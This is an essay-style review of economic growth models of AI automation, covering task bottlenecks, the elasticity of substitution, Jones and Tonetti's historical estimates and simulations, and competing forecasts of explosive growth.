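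Trammell's result depends on the idea production function being right, and economists still disagree about that. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell guesses that progress per researcher has declined mostly because ideas have become harder to find, but he also takes seriously a rival theory that many growth theorists hold. On that theory, a larger population develops more products, so research effort per product stays the same and growth doesn't speed up. One version assumes a limit on how fast anyone can improve a given production process, however many researchers work on it. He finds this fairly plausible, since perhaps no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would then cause at most a Type I explosion. Robots would build more robots at an ever faster rate, but the growth rate might rise relatively slowly.

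## How strongly would bottlenecks hold growth back?

When ε is below one, growth explodes in these models only if machines can do every essential task. Aghion and colleagues note that there is wide debate about whether AI will ever be able to do even all the essential cognitive tasks.

AI already does some research tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the example of AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts how proteins fold. But Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, pointed out that people still had to do other parts of research, such as deciding which hypothesis to test and which matrix to invert, even though computers could do the inversion very quickly.

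### Limits set by nature

Even a fully automated economy could be held back by a task that can't be done much better. Computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016. Power plants improved only modestly and have little room to improve further, because Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. If a superintelligence made some tasks infinitely productive but couldn't improve others, output would depend entirely on the others. Aghion and colleagues see computing as a warning, because the increase in speed did not accelerate economic growth.

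But a cap on efficiency doesn't cap quantity. If machines can build power plants, they can double the supply of electricity by building twice as many, even if each new plant is no better than the last. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that growth could still accelerate if machines do the remaining tasks cheaply and get somewhat better at them. So this objection is a good argument against infinite output, but a much weaker one against a long period of very fast growth.

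### When inventions replace each other too quickly

The chapter's appendix includes a model in which AI stops growth. The model uses the theory of creative destruction, in which firms pay for research because a new product earns profits until a better one displaces it.

Each innovation in the appendix takes two steps. First, a new general technology arrives, a step AI can speed up. Then human researchers find a product that uses it. Suppose each step takes five years on average and each innovation raises productivity by 10 percent, so that growth is about 1 percent a year. If AI makes the first step instantaneous, the full cycle takes five years instead of ten and growth doubles, as long as people do as much research as before.

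Aghion and colleagues argue that inventing a product pays less when it will be replaced sooner. In the limit, they conclude, the reward for human research falls to zero, so people stop doing it and growth stops.

They add two remarks that weaken this conclusion. If AI can also do the human step, growth can explode again. And if speeding up the first step costs money, firms lose their reason to pay for it as human research dwindles, so AI never gets fast enough to end growth. They concede in a footnote that growth could still end if this kind of AI became almost free.

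The result also doesn't seem to follow from the appendix's equations. In them, a product loses its profits only when people complete the human step of the next innovation. If people stopped doing research, nobody would displace the latest product, and inventing it would be more profitable than ever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a patent that earns 1 a year is worth 7.2 when both steps take five years, but only 4 when the first step takes no time. If people respond by doing half as much research, its value rises back to 6.7. Faster AI therefore weakens the incentive for human research in this model but doesn't remove it.

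### The value of infinite productivity in part of the economy

How much a bottleneck matters depends on ε. Jones and Tonetti show this by asking how much richer the economy would be if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed.

The case of ε = 0.5 is easiest. Output in the goods model was then one divided by a sum, and each group of tasks contributed a term whose share of the sum equalled the group's share of spending. If a group with share s becomes infinitely productive, its term vanishes. The sum shrinks to 1−s of its former size, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). For other elasticities, the factor is

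(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε)).

The table shows the resulting gain in GDP.

| ε | Software (2% of GDP) | A third of GDP | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP to represent all cognitive work, assuming that it earns half of all labour income. Jones's essay has a similar calculation, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. In that calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. This matches the table's entry for ε = 0.2. With ε = 0.5, the same AI would double GDP.

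The formula also holds the output of every other task fixed. This is reasonable for software alone but not for cognitive work as a whole, because the people who used to do that work could move to other tasks. Suppose that capital, cognitive work and other work each earn a third of GDP, and that every cognitive worker moves to other work and does it as well as the people already there. With ε = 0.5, GDP then doubles instead of rising by 50 percent. With ε = 0.3, it rises by 48 percent instead of 19. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the gain would start near the lower figure and move towards the higher one.

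### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti set ε at 0.3. They rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which are almost always below one. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7.

These figures should be upper limits for ε. When wages rise, a firm can shift its spending between tasks, which is what ε measures, but it can also automate more tasks, and the estimates include both responses.

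Computers provide a more direct clue. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are now widely used. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if ε is below one.

The evidence that ε is below one is fairly good, but its exact value is much less certain, and the gains are very sensitive to it. The gain from making a third of GDP infinitely productive is 19 percent if ε is 0.3 and 158 percent if it is 0.7.

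### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to explain American growth since 1950. They let people and machines improve at different rates, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. Productivity therefore rises only after the switch, as the machine improves faster than a person would have. If the difference is 3.6 percent a year, after twenty years the machine does the task for about half of what a person would cost.

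To measure this, they needed to know what share of tasks firms had automated at each date. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, private businesses as a whole had automated 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means that they automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks every year.

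In the goods model, automation works like better labour. With ε = 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year has the same effect as making workers 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 percent more productive. The productivity growth that Jones and Tonetti actually find for labour is 2.3 percent. This leaves about −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at particular tasks and for all other sources of productivity growth combined. (The official data already strip out the effect of more education.)

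They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving. The economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the growth that additional capital and labour don't explain. Machines would have kept doing the same third of the tasks, and their share of income would have fallen to almost nothing.

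That striking result depends heavily on estimates from ChatGPT. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated pace, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, and nearly all the growth came from other sources. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The choice of ε matters less here, since lowering it to 0.1 still leaves a loss of at least 57 percent.

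### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation depend on research. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and firms then automate more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. Ideas also get harder to find, with φ at −2. In the model's slow case, machines improve as quickly as they have in American business as a whole. In its fast case, all machines improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve.

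Growth accelerates in both the slow and fast cases. In the slow case it reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than under constant growth. In the fast case growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the fast case becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

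These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper and are still changing. The January draft had a gain of 19 percent by 2060 in its main case. In slides from 1 May, Jones renamed the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In that case, growth now reaches 13 percent by 2040, when income is 3.2 times what it would be on the old trend. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, which the United States has not had, so the dates it gives are less informative than the pace of change.

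The slow case is less tame than it looks. What matters is how much income per person eventually rises if the economy, and with it the research budget, becomes 1 percent larger. This number plays the same role as γ in the chapter, and growth explodes if it is above one. It is 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, a value of 0.95 implies long-run growth of

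0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19%

a year, although the economy needs well over a century to get near it. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent. In the January draft the number was above one, so modest revisions to the historical data were enough to turn an eventual explosion into steady growth.

Bottlenecks delay rapid growth in these simulations more than they prevent it. Even if 3 percent of tasks never become automated, income in the slow case follows almost the same path for 75 years as it would without that limit. After that, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose by introspection.

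The model probably makes growth accelerate too slowly because it assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so firms can't automate it any sooner than nursing or plumbing. If AI takes over research first, new ideas should arrive faster than in the simulations. Aghion has also been more optimistic about the near term. In a 2024 paper cited by Jones and Tonetti, he and Simon Bunel calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. That would make the economy about 7 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, more than half of what the slow case adds in forty. Aghion and Bunel were responding to Daron Acemoglu, who had estimated less than 0.1 points a year.

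In his essay, Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth, but he expects the large gains only once machines do the vast majority of the essential tasks. The harms could come long before then, because a chain fails when a single link breaks. For example, someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do enormous damage by hacking the financial system.

### What if automation speeds up?

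A bottleneck task holds growth down only while people still do it. If the 1 percent pace of automation in the goods example doubled every decade, the limit labour places on output would rise by about 2, 4, 8 and then 16 percent a year, even though people would always have some tasks left.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) find that growth can explode in this way. In their model, research in one sector can help research in others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's findings, since growth explodes in their fast case too. The disagreement is over how fast automation will be.

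Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor, criticising Jones and Tonetti in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks ε is the wrong thing to argue about because it stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around 2030, whereas the slow case implies the 2040s or later, and attributes almost all of the disagreement about growth to that difference. He forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 and thinks energy is more likely than labour to constrain it.

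In the goods model with ε = 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year would require firms to automate about 21 percent of the remaining tasks every year and to have enough machines to do them. The historical rate of automation is 1.7 percent a year, and even the computer industry reached only 4.2 percent.

History may be a poor guide here, because Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But Bayesian Investor relies mainly on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, and the claim that physical tasks will follow the same pattern is the least certain step in the argument. Jones gives a good counterexample, self-driving cars. People still do most of the driving more than 20 years after a robot car won a desert race held by the American defence agency DARPA in 2005.

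Bottlenecks also arise within research. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* recounts, Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. In the task model, an AI lab with a fixed stock of chips could get stuck if AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, because the same chips have to cover more work. It could also get stuck if AI becomes more efficient but takes on no new tasks, because human researchers then limit the lab's progress.

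A lab that avoided both problems would speed up progress in AI, but not necessarily GDP growth. AI could improve very quickly while other work, such as wiring buildings and looking after patients, still depended on people.
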